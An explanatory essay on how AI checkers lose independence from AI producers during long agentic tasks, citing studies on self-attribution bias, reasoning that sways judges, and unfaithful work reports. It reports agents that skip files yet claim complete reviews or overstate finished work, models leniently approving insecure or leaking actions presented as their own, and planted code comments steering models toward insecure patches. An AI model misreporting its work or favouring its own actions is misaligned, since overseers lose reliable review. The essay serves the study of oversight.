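# Keeping a checker independent of the producer during long AI tasks

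## What an independent check is and how a long task can weaken it

When an AI model or agent (the producer) does a piece of work, another model, agent or person (the checker) often reviews the result before anyone relies on it. The check is independent if the checker is no more likely to miss an error because the producer made it. Otherwise, both can rely on the same false assumption, and the checker's approval of the resulting error looks the same as its approval of sound work.

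Task length matters now because AI agents can finish jobs with many dependent stages. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in May 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. This means METR expects the model to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long, though it considers readings above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, says the newest models can manage tasks that would take a person about a working week. Success still falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October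 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four hours of human work and 35% of those worth four to eight.

### The parts of an agent system

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a program runs it in a loop. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a test, then the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This program is called the harness (METR calls it a scaffold). It supplies the tools and memory, sets the order of work and, where a producer and a checker work together, controls what passes between them.

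A model answers using only what it learned in training and its context, which is all the text it has been given. Most harnesses divide the context by role. The system role holds standing instructions from whoever built the application, the user role holds the request, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier output, and the tool role holds results from files, searches and tests. A harness can put any text under any role, so the role doesn't prove who wrote the text. For example, a checker could receive the sentence "amounts are in dollars" as a customer's instruction, as a database record or as something the checker appears to have written earlier.

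A fresh session is a new run of a model that starts without any earlier conversation. It uses the same weights as before, and its context contains only what the harness puts there.

The artifact is the thing under review, such as a code change, a report or a spreadsheet. The producer's account of the artifact often doesn't match it. In typical cases described on Quilt's company blog, the agent reports that it ran the tests when it ran two of six, or that it updated the documentation when it updated one place out of three. Checkers give inaccurate accounts too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents skipped files they were told to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed a complete review or didn't mention the skipped files. An approval is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows what the checker opened.

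### An invented example: dollars and cents

Suppose a software company has an agent move its billing code from an old system to a new one. The job has ten stages, and a checker reviews each stage before the next begins. The old database stores every amount in whole cents, but at stage 2 the producer writes the code that reads those amounts and assumes they are in dollars. A charge of $49.99 is stored as 4999, so the new system will bill the customer $4,999.

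The checker notices that nothing in the change establishes the unit, so it asks the producer. The producer replies that the column is named "amount_usd" and that values in the thousands are normal for yearly contracts with businesses. This sounds reasonable but doesn't settle the question, because "usd" could label an amount counted in either dollars or cents. The checker accepts the explanation and approves the stage. The harness then adds "Amounts in dollars, confirmed in review" to the project notes.

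At stage 4 the producer writes tests with sample amounts in dollars, and the tests pass. At stage 6 it builds the tax calculation, again assuming dollars. At stage 8 the invoice totals come out far above last year's. The checker, which now has the notes and seven of its own approvals to read, attributes the difference to new customers. It considers the unit settled, so it does not ask about it again. No one has opened the old system's documentation or compared a migrated charge with a real invoice.

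The checker asked the right question at stage 2. Between then and stage 8, it gained no evidence about the unit, only a lot of text based on an assumed answer.

Errors of this kind are hard to see because the results look plausible. In another experiment that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites, researchers fed agents faulty tool results. The agents flagged an explicit error message in 91% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59%. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found that coding agents build on broken assumptions without being able to tell, and that models reviewing a finished implementation barely beat chance. Unit errors also happen without language models. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 to a unit-conversion error in software, and its *Tailoring IV&V project selections* lists that loss among the failures that rigorous independent review could have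 caught.

### Training, context and conclusions

A producer and a checker can share three things.

The producer and checker share training when they are the same model or were trained on similar data. Both may then accept "amount_usd" for the same reason. Using a different model as the checker reduces this overlap but doesn't remove it, because different models still make some of the same errors.

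A checker and a producer share context when the checker reads the producer's conversation, notes or summary. The checker then already has the producer's explanation in mind when it examines the work. GitLab, which sells software development tools, says in its guidance on reviewing agents' code that a checker with the author's assumptions agrees because its inputs matched the author's, whether or not the output is correct. This is engineering advice, and GitLab gives no measurements to support it.

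The producer and checker share conclusions when the checker receives earlier verdicts. These verdicts are strictly part of the context, but they deserve separate treatment because they weaken the check in a different way. The checker can still examine and reject the reason in the producer's remark about yearly contracts, but the line "confirmed in review" contains only a statement that the question is closed. A harness could also pass on the remark and withhold the verdict.

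The checker and producer share more context and conclusions as a task goes on. At stage 1 of the billing job, the checker has the request and one small change. By stage 8, it has seven rounds of explanation and approval. The overlap in their training stays the same, although a particular stage may expose it. A fresh session removes the shared context and conclusions, unless the harness restores them through a notes file, but it doesn't change the overlap in training.

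| How the harness sets up the checker | Training | Context | Conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the producer, in the same conversation, to confirm its work | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Starts the same model afresh with the full transcript | Shared | Shared | Shared, if the transcript includes verdicts |
| Starts the same model afresh with only the request and the artifact | Shared | Not shared | Not shared |
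| Starts a different model with the full transcript | Partly shared | Shared | Shared, if the transcript includes verdicts |
| Starts a different model with only the request and the artifact | Partly shared | Not shared | Not shared |

The last row is close to what UT Austin's teaching slides, *Models should verify each other*, recommend. In their arrangement, the checker is another company's model in a fresh session. It can read the code but not edit it, and it receives the recorded change without the producer's diagnosis.

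Some working systems already separate the checker from the producer in this way. *Solver Agent* (2026), a system for calculations in theoretical physics, has the main model write its derivation into a ledger, entry by entry. One checker receives only a single entry and the full text of the entries that entry depends on. It has its own instructions and computing tools, so it can derive a quantity again without relying on the original calculation. The system's builders intend this separation to lower the risk that a checker reproduces the solver's reasoning. In the billing job, this design would still have a weak point, because stage 8 depends on stage 2 and the checker at stage 8 would therefore receive the claim about dollars as background. *Solver Agent* also has another checker that works backwards from the final answer to the problem statement and looks for assumptions missing from the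 record.

### What shared errors cost

Suppose the producer makes an error in 10% of stages and the checker catches 80% of errors. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the producer's mistakes, 2% of stages stay wrong. Now suppose half of the errors rest on an assumption that the checker shares, and the checker misses all of those. The shared errors leave 5% of stages wrong, and the checker misses one in five of the other errors, which adds another 1%. The total is 6%, three times as much as before, although the checker is just as skilled. Its overall catch rate has dropped from 80% to 40%. The lower figure is its effective recall, which *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) distinguishes from its nominal recall. Missing every shared error is a harsh assumption, but a checker that caught one in five of them would still leave 5% of stages wrong.

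*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) has a formula for carrying such rates through a whole task. Let *p* be the chance that a stage is right before review and *c* the checker's catch rate. Let *r* be the chance that the producer repairs an error once the checker has flagged it. Checkers also flag correct work: *f* is how often that happens, and *b* is the chance that the needless "correction" breaks something. After review, a stage is right with probability

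*p′* = *p*(1 − *fb*) + (1 − *p*)*cr*

and a task of *n* stages comes out wholly right with probability *p′* to the power *n*. Take *p* as 0.9, and assume that the producer repairs every flagged error and that false alarms do no damage. A catch rate of 80% then gives an 82% chance that all ten stages are right. At 40% the chance is 54%, and with no checker at all it is 35%.

The formula treats stages as independent, but in the billing job a wrong unit at stage 2 spoils much of what follows. Assuming perfect repair is also optimistic. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands, using the TerminalBench2.1 benchmark. The agents almost always checked their own work, but many wrong results passed the check, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. If *r* is one half, the 2% and 6% above become 6% and 8%.

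False alarms also matter, because review improves a task only if it fixes more than it breaks, that is, only if (1 − *p*)*cr* is greater than *pfb*. If shared assumptions halve the catch rate, half as much damage from false alarms is enough to make the task better off without the checker.

### Independent verification and validation

Software engineers had a discipline for this problem long before language models, called independent verification and validation. In 1986 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers approved standard 1012 on plans for such work (IEEE, 1986), and the US government adopted it for federal use. The current edition (IEEE, 2025) covers whole systems and hardware as well as software. NASA set up its own programme in 1993, after recommendations from the National Research Council and the commission on the Challenger accident.

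NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023) takes its definitions of verification and validation from IEEE 1012. Verification asks whether the products of a phase meet the conditions set at the start of that phase. Validation asks whether the product solves the right problem and meets its users' needs, including whether it uses "the proper system assumptions". The billing job could pass verification at every stage after the second while failing validation, because "amounts in dollars" has become one of the conditions. Writers on AI agents seldom keep to this distinction. *VReAct* (2026) notes that they use "verification" for anything from a model's criticism of its own answer to formal proof, and that an automatic test passes any artifact whose fault it doesn't check for. This happens at stage 4 of the billing job, where the tests themselves are in dollars.

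The "independent" part has three dimensions, which a committee reviewing the Space Shuttle's software set out in the National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*:

- Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in the development and form their understanding of the problem "without influence from the development team". They should have their own tools too, or run extra tests on any tools they share with the developers.
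- Managerial independence means that an outside organisation runs the review and decides what to examine, by what methods and when.
- Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the review budget, so that the project cannot starve the review of money.

Technical independence corresponds most closely to keeping context and conclusions apart, but the other two kinds also have counterparts in an agent system. If the producer writes the checker's instructions or picks the files it sees, managerial independence is lost, even when the checker is a different model in a fresh session. If the producer and checker share one limit on model calls, a producer that overruns leaves fewer for review, which resembles the pressure that a separate budget guards against. The comparison is weakest on training, because two sessions of one model have identical weights, while two engineering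 teams consist of different people.

A drawback of distance, the US Air Force told the same committee, is that a review team's findings take longer to reach the developers the further the team is from daily development. The National Academies placed "embedded" review at the near end of the scale. Embedded reviewers work alongside the developers, attend the same meetings and use the same checklists. Feedback is quick, but the reviewers risk "unconsciously approving faulty group decisions". A checker that stays in one conversation with the producer for all ten stages of the billing job is in much the same position.

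## When the work under review appears as the checker's own

When a coding agent finishes a patch and the user asks whether it is correct, the patch sits in the conversation under the assistant role, with the rest of the model's output. A harness could instead open a fresh session and present the patch for review under the user role. The patch and the model's weights are the same either way, but models often rate the patch higher when it sits under the assistant role. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) named this tendency of models to judge an action as more correct or less risky when the conversation presents it as their own.

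### One patch in three places

Khullar and colleagues compared three placements of the patch under review. In the baseline, a new conversation opens with the patch in a user turn, and nothing implies who wrote it. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In the same-turn condition, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

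They also varied who had really written the work. A test is on-policy when the model judges work it has just produced. In an off-policy test, the model judges a fixed example by another model or a person, which the experimenters can insert into the assistant turn so that it looks like the model's own output. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came out in August 2025.

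To test judgments of correctness, they used SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch solves them. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed, had the models write patches and asked for ratings out of 10. They scored the ratings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

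GPT-5's ratings of its own patches scored 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. So the model ranked a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 pair in 100 in the baseline, where it saw the work afresh, and in about 11 pairs in 100 when it rated the work in the same response that produced it. The drop came mostly from failing patches, whose ratings rose more than those of passing patches.

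A baseline of 0.99 is very high for a model that reads a patch without running it, especially compared with the near-chance reviews in *BOBA*, so the choice of issues probably explains part of it. The drop between placements is easier to trust because the patches stayed the same.

To test safety, the experimenters planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from the project's maintainers, with requests for insecure work such as database queries open to attack. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied and asked the model whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the patch appeared as the model's own.

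In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction, where the model rated its own action as riskier, were five to ten times less common.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias.

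Stating who wrote the work also had little effect. The experimenters kept an unsafe patch in the user turn and changed only whether they attributed it to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the patch was in the assistant turn. A harness can therefore truthfully tell a fresh session that the same model wrote the patch without changing the ratings much. This comparison doesn't show whether a disclaimer would help if the patch stayed in the assistant turn.

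### Why tests on fixed examples overrate self-checking

Teams often test a checker by having the model rate old patches with known outcomes, but much of the bias disappears in this kind of off-policy test. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even with the patches in the assistant turn. This comparison changes the rater as well as the authorship, so the result alone could reflect a difference between the two models. But Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, and the inflation was strongest when the same model wrote and rated the patch. On fixed essays, seven of the ten models even became harsher, on average, when the essay appeared as their own.

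A rough calculation shows how many more errors this can let through. Suppose a team uses fixed examples to set the checker's pass mark so that it wrongly rejects 5% of good patches. If the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, a checker with an AUROC of 0.99 catches 95% of bad patches at that mark. With an AUROC of 0.89 and the same rate of wrong rejections, it catches 54%. In a task where the producer makes errors in 10% of stages and repairs every error the checker catches, the share of stages that stay wrong rises from 0.5% to 4.6%, and the team's test on fixed examples would not reveal the increase.

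Fixed examples sometimes expose the bias. Khullar and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios of computer use, half of them with phishing or scam emails, and found meaningful shifts in risk ratings even though the models had not chosen the actions. However, a checker that shows no bias on fixed examples may still be biased.

One reason to keep the weaker arrangement is that it can save computation. A follow-up question in the same conversation can reuse earlier processing of the transcript, while a fresh session has to process its input again.

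### Errors that a model can correct but leaves standing

A lenient rating could mean that the model no longer sees the error, or that it could see the error and doesn't act on it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, had already separated the two. Tsui put an identical error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and let the model continue. The "self-correction blind spot" is the share of corrections that go missing when the error moves into the model's reply:

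blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Difficulty doesn't explain it, because on questions as easy as 1 + 1, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message but 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, so they already had the ability to correct such errors but weren't using it.

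Tsui warns that the 64.5% comes from inserted errors and isn't an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in real use. But small models, of 7 to 8 billion parameters, corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors they had made themselves when Tsui presented those errors as a user's. They left the rest uncorrected whether the errors appeared as their own or as a user's, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to fix them, which moving the work can't supply.

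Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested how much of the gap comes from the role label alone. They inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's recorded thoughts and kept only the problems where the model continued without correcting it. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning, in some runs after adding a copy of the false step as a user message, a calculator result or an entry in the system's memory. They used a checksum to confirm that the copy was identical to the original.

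The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. In ten of the combinations, the copy significantly raised the share of runs in which the model named and rejected the false step. With the most effective role, the gains ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points, and Claude Sonnet 4's share rose from 53% to 93%. Nine of the ten increases remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

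Repetition can't explain much of this. On Qwen2.5-72B, a second copy inside the model's thoughts added 7 points, while a copy in memory added 53. When the prompt warned that earlier thoughts might contain errors, the same model named the false step in only 3% of runs, compared with 17% under the ordinary request for an audit.

Naming an error and reaching the right answer turned out to be separate things. Chen and colleagues scored both for two large open models on arithmetic problems:

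| Where the false step appears | Qwen2.5-72B names the error | Qwen2.5-72B final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B names the error | Llama-3.3-70B final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the model's thoughts | 17% | 77% | 0% | 70% |
| Also in a user message | 43% | 87% | 60% | 80% |
| Also in a calculator result | 43% | 77% | 3% | 87% |
| Also in system memory | 70% | 80% | 87% | 57% |

None of the changes in final answers is statistically significant. When the false step appeared only in its thoughts, Llama never named the error, but it usually recomputed the value and got the answer right. So relabelling doesn't improve final answers, but it does get the model to point out errors. That matters a good deal for a checker, whose job is to report them. If it works around a wrong number without mentioning it, the number stays in the artifact.

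The gains were also measured only on problems where the model had already failed to correct the step, so they don't show how often relabelling would help in ordinary work. An external role protects only while the model is free to question what it reads. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from memory in 3% of runs by default, but in 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true. In the billing job, the note "Amounts in dollars, confirmed in review" would be close to being treated as true by instruction if the harness also told the checker to rely on the project notes.

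### What could cause the bias

One possible explanation is commitment, meaning that after an answer appears in a model's own turn, its later output may tend to stay consistent with that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to keep its earlier answer when it could see that answer, and that the effect nearly disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave models moral dilemmas with planted answers they had not preferred. The models switched to the planted answer far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment than when it came from a user or another AI.

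However, committing to an answer doesn't always make a model's next answer agree with it. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a Yes or No in a model's previous turn and then asked an unrelated question. Within each model, the earlier answer left a trace along a single internal direction that was the same across topics. Pushing the model along that direction moved the next answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, but for 96% in one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507.

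Commitment also doesn't fit the off-policy results well. A stranger's patch in the assistant turn should commit the model as much as its own patch would, but in the coding tests it mostly didn't. Recognition of familiar text fits these results better, since a model finds its own output more predictable than other text. Khullar and colleagues think that models must recognise their own answers in some way. But a model could recognise its patch just as well in a user turn, where it rates the patch more harshly, so recognition could explain the results only in combination with placement. The evidence that models can recognise their own code is also mixed. *Style, Not Self* (2026) describes conflicting earlier findings and traces models' guesses about authorship to surface features of style.

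Another explanation is role training. Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it to respond to users and tools, which gives it little practice in challenging its own output. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the training data. The median example in the ordinary sets had none, while the medians in two sets written by reasoning models were 30 and 170. Further training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples, most of which contained corrections, cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot to begin with, as this explanation predicts.

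Role training alone doesn't explain why real authorship affected Khullar and colleagues' results, or why reasoning models were still lenient in their tests. Part of the reason may be that Tsui let a model continue solving a problem, whereas Khullar and colleagues asked models to grade finished work. A model could learn to backtrack while solving a problem and still grade finished work leniently.

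Khullar and colleagues leave the mechanism behind the bias to future work. All three accounts support having the harness show the work as outside input in a fresh session, though they don't settle how many more errors such a review catches. If recognition drives the bias, a checker from another model family should help further, while newer training methods may shrink the bias without any change to the harness if role training is the cause.

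### Preference for one's own style

Self-attribution bias differs from self-preference, which is a judge's habit of scoring its own writing above other writers'. Researchers measure self-preference by comparing different texts, so a judge may favour its own text because that text is better. Tests of self-attribution bias keep the text the same and change only where it appears in the conversation, so quality can't explain the result. A fresh session helps with self-attribution bias because it takes the work out of the checker's own turn, but it leaves the style of the work unchanged, so self-preference may remain.

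Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style from the comparison by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each choose 20 story elements from 200 ready-made sentences. The models then judged all the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher marks on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. The judges' overall preference for their own selections disappeared once the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same marks.

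Reviewer severity also explains most of the pattern in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), where three coding agents reviewed their own and each other's research papers. Each agent's papers got their lowest marks from Codex and their highest from Kimi Code.

When Chae and colleagues then added labels, the judges gave an average of 4.9 on a seven-point scale to selections labelled "your own selection" and 4.5 to those attributed to another language model, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured the selections labelled as their own. The effect is similar in size to Khullar and colleagues' result on stated authorship, although the two appear to conflict. A shift of 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and half a point out of ten is 5%. The story experiment used closely matched pairs, which can reveal a small, consistent shift, and rating stories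 leaves more room for judgement than assessing a security hole. Labels probably do have a small effect, well below the largest effects of placement.

### Evidence from 2026 models

Chen and colleagues published in June 2026 but worked with older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Several of their stronger baselines left little room for improvement. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, named the false step in every run, regardless of where the step appeared, but each condition had only 10 to 13 runs.

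Later evidence is mixed. The label effect that Chae and colleagues measured is present in models from 2026, but *Beyond Sycophancy* found that a model's supposed past judgment strongly influenced the older models it tested and had much less influence on the newer ones. Neither study repeats the comparison of same-turn, previous-turn and fresh-context ratings of a model's own code. The effect probably runs in the same direction in a 2026 model, but its size is unknown, so a harness builder would need to measure it on work that the model has just produced.

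### Checkers that propose fixes

Khullar and colleagues tested neither conversations of many turns nor compaction, in which a summary replaces the earlier conversation, so any implications for long tasks are inferences. Checkers often suggest a repair along with an objection. Suppose that at stage 8 of the billing job the checker had objected to the high totals and proposed that the code divide each total by 100 before printing the invoice. The producer does so, and the invoices look right, but the stored amounts and the tax records are still a hundred times too large. At stage 9 the checker reviews a change based on an idea it proposed in an earlier turn, which is close to the previous-turn condition with on-policy work. It may well be too lenient with the part of the code that most needs another look.

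*Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) reports a null result that limits how far this concern generalizes. The researchers had models write drafts that broke a simple formatting or wording rule, then offered a fix, confirmed by a program, either to the model that wrote the draft, in its own conversation, or to a different model in a new one. The models that wrote the drafts rejected 15.3% of these fixes and the fresh models 20.4%, so the writers showed no sign of defending their own work. The test used 85 drafts and four older mid-range models, and it can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. It also gave the writer a specific correction, whereas at stage 9 the checker has to find the fault in its own idea unprompted.

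It may also help that the producer's code, with the fix in it, reaches the checker as a tool result or a user message. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a copy under an external role still helped when it arrived a turn later. But several stages of a project last longer than one turn, and the checker can add another proposal in each round. After enough proposals, the checker has helped design the artifact and is no longer technically independent. A harness can slow this down by asking the checker to describe the defect and its evidence without writing the repair. If the checker does write a repair, a session that has never seen the proposal can review the result.

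## What the checker absorbs from the producer's reasoning and summaries

A fresh session keeps the work from appearing in the checker's own turn, but harnesses often send the producer's account of the work along with it. This account may be the producer's reasoning (the steps a model writes before its answer, also called its chain of thought), bug diagnosis, progress notes or closing summary. Any of these can pass the producer's mistakes on to the checker.

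### The billing job with and without the explanation

Suppose a checker in a fresh session reviews stage 2 of the billing job, the producer's code for reading the old amounts. It receives the request, the code, some sample rows and a note from the producer: "The column amount_usd holds dollars, so the amounts need no conversion. Values in the thousands are yearly contracts." The checker sees that the code copies each amount unchanged, which matches the note, and approves it.

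If the harness leaves out the note, the checker has to work out what 4999 means, because the request says that customers' bills must stay the same and the unit isn't clear from the code. It may open the old system's documentation or look up an old invoice, and either would expose the error. It may also read the column name and assume dollars, as the producer did. Leaving out the note doesn't guarantee the right answer, but the checker still has to decide what the unit is, which is harder than deciding whether the code matches the note's explanation.

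A diagnosis narrows the checker's search in a similar way. If the producer reports at stage 8 that totals rose because the company gained customers, the checker may count customers and never compare an invoice. One common misunderstanding listed in UT Austin's slides is that sharing the diagnosis helps a reviewer check the fix faster. Sharing it may well speed up the check, but partly because the checker considers fewer causes.

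*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined cases where AI checkers wrongly approved solutions to programming problems. For several checkers, shortcuts accounted for 92% to 100% of these mistakes. Most often, the checker restated the producer's claims as if that were verification.

### Judging an answer with and without its reasoning

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured how the producer's reasoning changes a checker's verdict. A producer model answered questions from public test sets, writing out its reasoning first. A checker then judged each answer under two conditions. In one it saw only the question *q* and the answer *a*, and in the other it also saw the reasoning *r*. If the verdict *J* is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, the effect of the reasoning on one answer is

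Δ*J* = *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*) − *J*(*q*, *a*)

This is +1 when the reasoning turns a rejection into an acceptance, −1 when it does the reverse, and 0 when the verdict stays the same. The checkers could only answer whether they were "certain" or "uncertain" that the answer was correct, so a rejection may mean only that the checker was unsure.

The table shows the share of wrong answers that four checkers accepted on 500 short factual questions. Tu and colleagues report wrong answers accepted as a share of all answers, so each figure in the table is theirs divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

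| Checker | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, answer only | Qwen3-8B's wrong answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, answer only | DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, accepted far more wrong answers when it could read the reasoning behind them. The stronger checkers resisted Qwen3-8B's reasoning, and two of them used it to catch more errors. But when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model, every checker in the table accepted far more wrong answers. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible and well organised even when its answer is wrong. This is worrying for long tasks because the producer is usually a strong model.

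Seeing Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude's verdicts from 76% to 84%, but it also raised the share of right answers that Claude rejected from 9% to 44%. Since 77% of the answers in this test were wrong, a stricter checker could score better without being better at telling right from wrong. If half the answers had been right and Claude had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as in this test, seeing the reasoning would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%. DeepSeek's would have risen slightly, from 73% to 76%.

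Seeing the producer's reasoning helped the checkers more clearly with school mathematics. Without it, GPT-4o rejected about a third of DeepSeek's correct answers, and 66% of its verdicts were correct. With it, 95% were correct. The reasoning was unusually useful because the checkers couldn't work through the problem before giving a verdict. But GPT-4o also accepted more wrong answers when it saw the reasoning, 16 of 22 compared with 5 without it.

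These effects occur partly because reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. When asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", Qwen3-8B placed the song on the wrong album and then built a consistent story around the wrong person. The billing job has the same structure after stage 2. Tu and colleagues also found that checkers respond to how smoothly the reasoning reads. As a checker, Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of answers with their original reasoning, but 61% when the experimenters added four true but irrelevant statements, such as the length of a year, to the start of that reasoning. Adding the same statements at the end reduced acceptance only to 86%.

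A separate checker that reads the producer's reasoning can be about as lenient as the producer. Qwen3-8B accepted 61% of its own answers when it judged them immediately after writing them. As a separate checker, it accepted 54% when it saw only the answer and 62% when it also read the reasoning. Qwen3-14B showed the same pattern, while Qwen3-32B accepted most answers in every condition.

### A lower threshold without better judgment

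A checker that approves more wrong answers may have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or it may have a lower threshold for approving any answer. Signal detection theory, a statistical method for analysing such decisions, separates the two by comparing how often the checker rejects wrong answers with how often it rejects right ones.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI checkers that judged answers to questions about images, including charts and medical images. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the explanation beside it. Without an explanation, the checkers rejected 42.4% of wrong answers on average. A plain explanation reduced that to 29.7%, and a chain of thought to 28.6%. The share of right answers they rejected also fell, from 23.3% to about 12%. The explanations made the checkers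 more likely to accept answers, whether right or wrong, but did not clearly change their average ability to tell the two apart.

Overall accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points, because the extra approvals of right answers offset most of the extra approvals of wrong ones. A team that tracked only accuracy would hardly notice that the checker was approving more answers.

How much this matters depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a checker catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of sound stages. A shift in threshold as large as the one in this experiment would reduce those rates to about 67% and 5%. If the producer makes errors in 10% of stages, the checker then misses errors in 3.3% of stages instead of 2%, but false alarms drop from 9% of stages to about 4%. This is a poor trade in the billing job, where a false alarm only means that someone looks at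 one invoice, while a missed error multiplies customers' bills by a hundred.

Explanations designed to persuade worked no better on average than plain ones, so a producer can lead a checker to accept wrong answers without trying to mislead it. The explanation had to support the particular answer, since generic text made the checkers slightly stricter. Warning the checkers, or having them solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection. Two recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them, although on a second set of questions explanations made Luna reject fewer.

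### Comments and descriptions in code review

Similar experiments on code use much shorter claims. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave AI checkers correct and incorrect programs with added comments that didn't change what the programs did. With the comment "correct code", Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 35% of incorrect Python programs, up from 19%, and 83% of correct ones, up from 64%. Here too, the effect seems to be largely a lower threshold for accepting any program. Comments implying that an expert had written the code made little difference.

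Code comments that falsely described the task pushed verdicts the other way, toward rejection. GPT-4o accepted 87% of correct Java programs without such comments and 60% with them. It apparently compared the code with the comment, even though it also had the real task description.

These were older models, but newer ones show related effects. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, flagged vulnerable code less often when the prompt called it secure. However, most of the models also flagged at least 88% of repaired files when the wording was neutral.

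The problem extends to agents that operate websites. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) kept an agent's actions and screenshots fixed and changed only its stated reasoning, which led checkers to change correct verdicts of failure to success. False claims of progress had the most effect, even though the checkers had the screenshots. Warning the checkers not to trust the reasoning reduced the errors but didn't eliminate them.

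### Summaries that report intentions as finished work

Such claims also turn up in ordinary work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 work reports with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. They also examined a separate set of 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

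Many of these reports mix true statements with an unjustified conclusion. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request (a proposed code change awaiting review) never received the work. Asking for confirmation doesn't always help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent confirmed that all ten items were complete and the feature worked, but the developer then hit an error because the database lacked a column.

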